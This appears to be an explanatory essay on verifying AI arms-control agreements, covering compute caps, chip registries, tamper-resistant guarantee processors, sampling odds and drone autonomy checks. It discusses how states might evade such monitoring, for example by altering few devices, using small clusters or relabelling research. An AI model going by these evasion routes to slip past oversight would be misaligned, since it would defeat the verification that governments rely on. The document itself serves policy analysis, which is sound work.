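Whether inspectors can confirm compliance without learning much else depends partly on the technology. Daley uses two scales that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and an agreement needs closer monitoring when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspectors more likely to see things unrelated to the agreement.

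A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why many governments let them in. In biotechnology, a fermenter can also serve either purpose, making beer and vaccines or biological weapons, but the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, although Daley notes that disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed to this.

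| Technology | Can an observer tell military use from civilian use? | How widely do armies and economies use it? | How a rival might check a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships** | Yes | Widely, counting ships of all kinds | Watch the shipyards |
| **Uranium enrichment** | Only from inside the plant | Narrowly | Send inspectors |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Often for large ones, seldom for small drones | Widely, and more each year | Count the large ones and watch how armies use the rest |
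| **Military software** | Rarely, even with access to the code | Almost everywhere | No method that rivals are likely to accept |
| **Large computing clusters** | The building is visible, but its work is not | Widely | Check records of chips and training |

Military software is the hardest to verify. The same program might plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and an inspector who read enough of an army's code to know what it did would also learn how to defeat it. Computing clusters are more promising because training a powerful model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But one cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and weapons designers.

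### Monitoring AI computing

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain number of operations. Each could still train whatever it liked but would have to let the other monitor those runs. Both would gain some protection against surprise. A government that expected to gain a lasting lead would have no reason to sign.

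To trust such declarations, each side would need to know how many advanced chips the other had and how it was using them. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a registry that follows AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Each chip would have a second processor beside it in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could certify, for instance, that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the data or the method. Two blocs that did not trust each other could each supply one of these processors, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

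An international body would also take apart a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of the altered devices. If someone had altered only 100, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling therefore protects a limit better when breaking it takes many chips than when it takes only a few.

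*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, which is to record the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. This doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. But it covers only clusters that the other side knows about, so it would have to be combined with a chip registry or good intelligence.

Governments could not rely on most of these verification methods today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on chip metering, cryptographic proofs and hardware enforcement that nobody has yet developed to the necessary standard.

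### Separating the answer from the secrets

Better instruments would not necessarily make inspections acceptable. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the inspected state needs "demonstrable control" over what the other side collects. Researchers have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads, using devices that confirm two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. The missile sensor of the 1980s did something similar.

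Daley turns this idea into a design requirement called filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what else they see would not be enough. Daley says it is still unknown whether anyone can build such a system for AI computing that would withstand a hostile government. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leaks in six verification tasks, but these are far smaller than the task of monitoring a country.

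Even short answers can reveal sensitive information. Suppose a laboratory reports each week only whether it is carrying out a large training run. After a year, its rival has 52 answers that show how often the laboratory starts a new model and how long each one takes. Combined with satellite pictures and data on electricity use, they may show much more. The laboratory also has to consider what its rival could learn by keeping the answers and analysing them later with better AI.

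Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. AI makes monitoring data more revealing, so governments provide less of it. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand closer inspections. The prospect of closer inspections makes governments more afraid of spying. Better analysis could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes cheating easier to detect.

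Something like this has already happened between companies. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could say where its findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to trust METR on the rest. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company.

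Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar role between states for a third party that would see everything and report only whether each side was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and to keep its information from the other side's spies. After what the CIA did in Iraq, a government might reasonably withhold that trust.

### A fixed cap on a falling requirement

All these methods count operations, but a rival worries about what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose two governments cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations. After two years at that rate, a run at the cap would achieve what once took 36 times as much computing, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations. To hold capability steady, the governments would have to lower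 the cap to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure the effect of extra computing in only three families of models, and their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. After two years, a run at the cap could therefore match one that would originally have taken anywhere from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁹ operations. With a range that wide, negotiators would have trouble scheduling reductions in advance.

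Efficiency gains also make training harder to spot. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. After a 36-fold gain, about 800 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. A cluster that small is much easier to mistake for one run by an ordinary business.

A cap of 10²⁶ might already be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another user replied that the very largest models might still have used more. Even if so, a limit that applied only to those would miss several of the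 year's most capable models.

Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators use 10²⁵ operations instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At sixfold a year, efficiency gains would offset that tenfold reduction in about 15 months. A lower threshold also covers more models. Epoch AI points out that regulators must either deal with a growing number of models under a fixed threshold or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep the number manageable but leave more capable models uncovered.

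Governments could limit something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, which would account for more efficient methods in that stage. But Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and that a limit based on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. Models can also become more capable by using more computing power to answer a question, which neither a training cap nor this measure would cover.

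*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the computing companies use to improve their models. The limit would cover experiments that lead to more efficient methods, so it could slow the gains that erode a cap. However, monitors would need to know what each experiment was for, and companies could relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that matters. Monitors would still have to see far more of a laboratory's research than if they only counted operations.

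A declaration rule can survive efficiency gains better than a cap. If the threshold is out of date, some powerful models go undeclared, but the governments still learn about the largest runs and can revise the rule. Daley sees the amount of computing used in training as a useful warning sign for now, not a permanent measure of capability. The warning is useful only if it comes early, because a government that learns of a forbidden run after the other side has trained and copied the model can no longer prevent it.

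### Checking autonomy on the battlefield

Records from a data centre would not show whether a drone had chosen its own target. A drone that a pilot flies all the way can look identical to one that finishes the attack by itself, and an army can change the software after the inspectors leave. Autonomous drones use cheap chips and small models, so a limit on large training runs would hardly affect them.

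Aarne and Petrie consider putting their guarantee processors into weapons, so that a state could prove, for example, that its drones required human approval. They call the idea speculative. Someone would have to turn a phrase like "human control" into a rule that a chip could check. It would also have to be impossible for the army to swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war began, and the other side would need to confirm this without learning how the rest of the weapon worked. A chip can hardly detect whether it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

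A weapon could keep a sealed record of each approval for investigators to open after a suspicious strike. The record might show when an officer approved the target, but not whether the officer had properly checked it. It would also show where the unit had been, what it could detect and how quickly it made decisions. Disputes over strikes are most likely to arise during a war, when an army would not want its enemy to have any of this information.

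Watching what weapons do requires less access. If a state agreed to keep autonomous weapons away from a border, its neighbour could check with its own radar and satellites. If the state agreed not to use weapons that attack people without approval, soldiers and journalists could report attacks, and engineers could examine captured weapons. The proposed ban on destroying satellites relies on the same kind of evidence. But a satellite's destruction is unmistakable, whereas a drone that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link may be choosing a target or following its pilot's last command. The evidence also comes only after someone has used the weapon.

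How much proof a rival needs depends on what it would lose if the other side cheated. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is impossible when a state could quickly convert to military use, gain a large advantage and probably avoid detection. Battlefield autonomy meets all three conditions. An army whose drones the enemy can jam would gain a great deal by secretly installing better software. An automated nuclear launch system would bring its owner much less and endanger it too. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a president, not a program, would make the final decision. But a government that keeps a person in charge for its own safety has little reason to cheat, so its rival can accept the promise on much weaker evidence.
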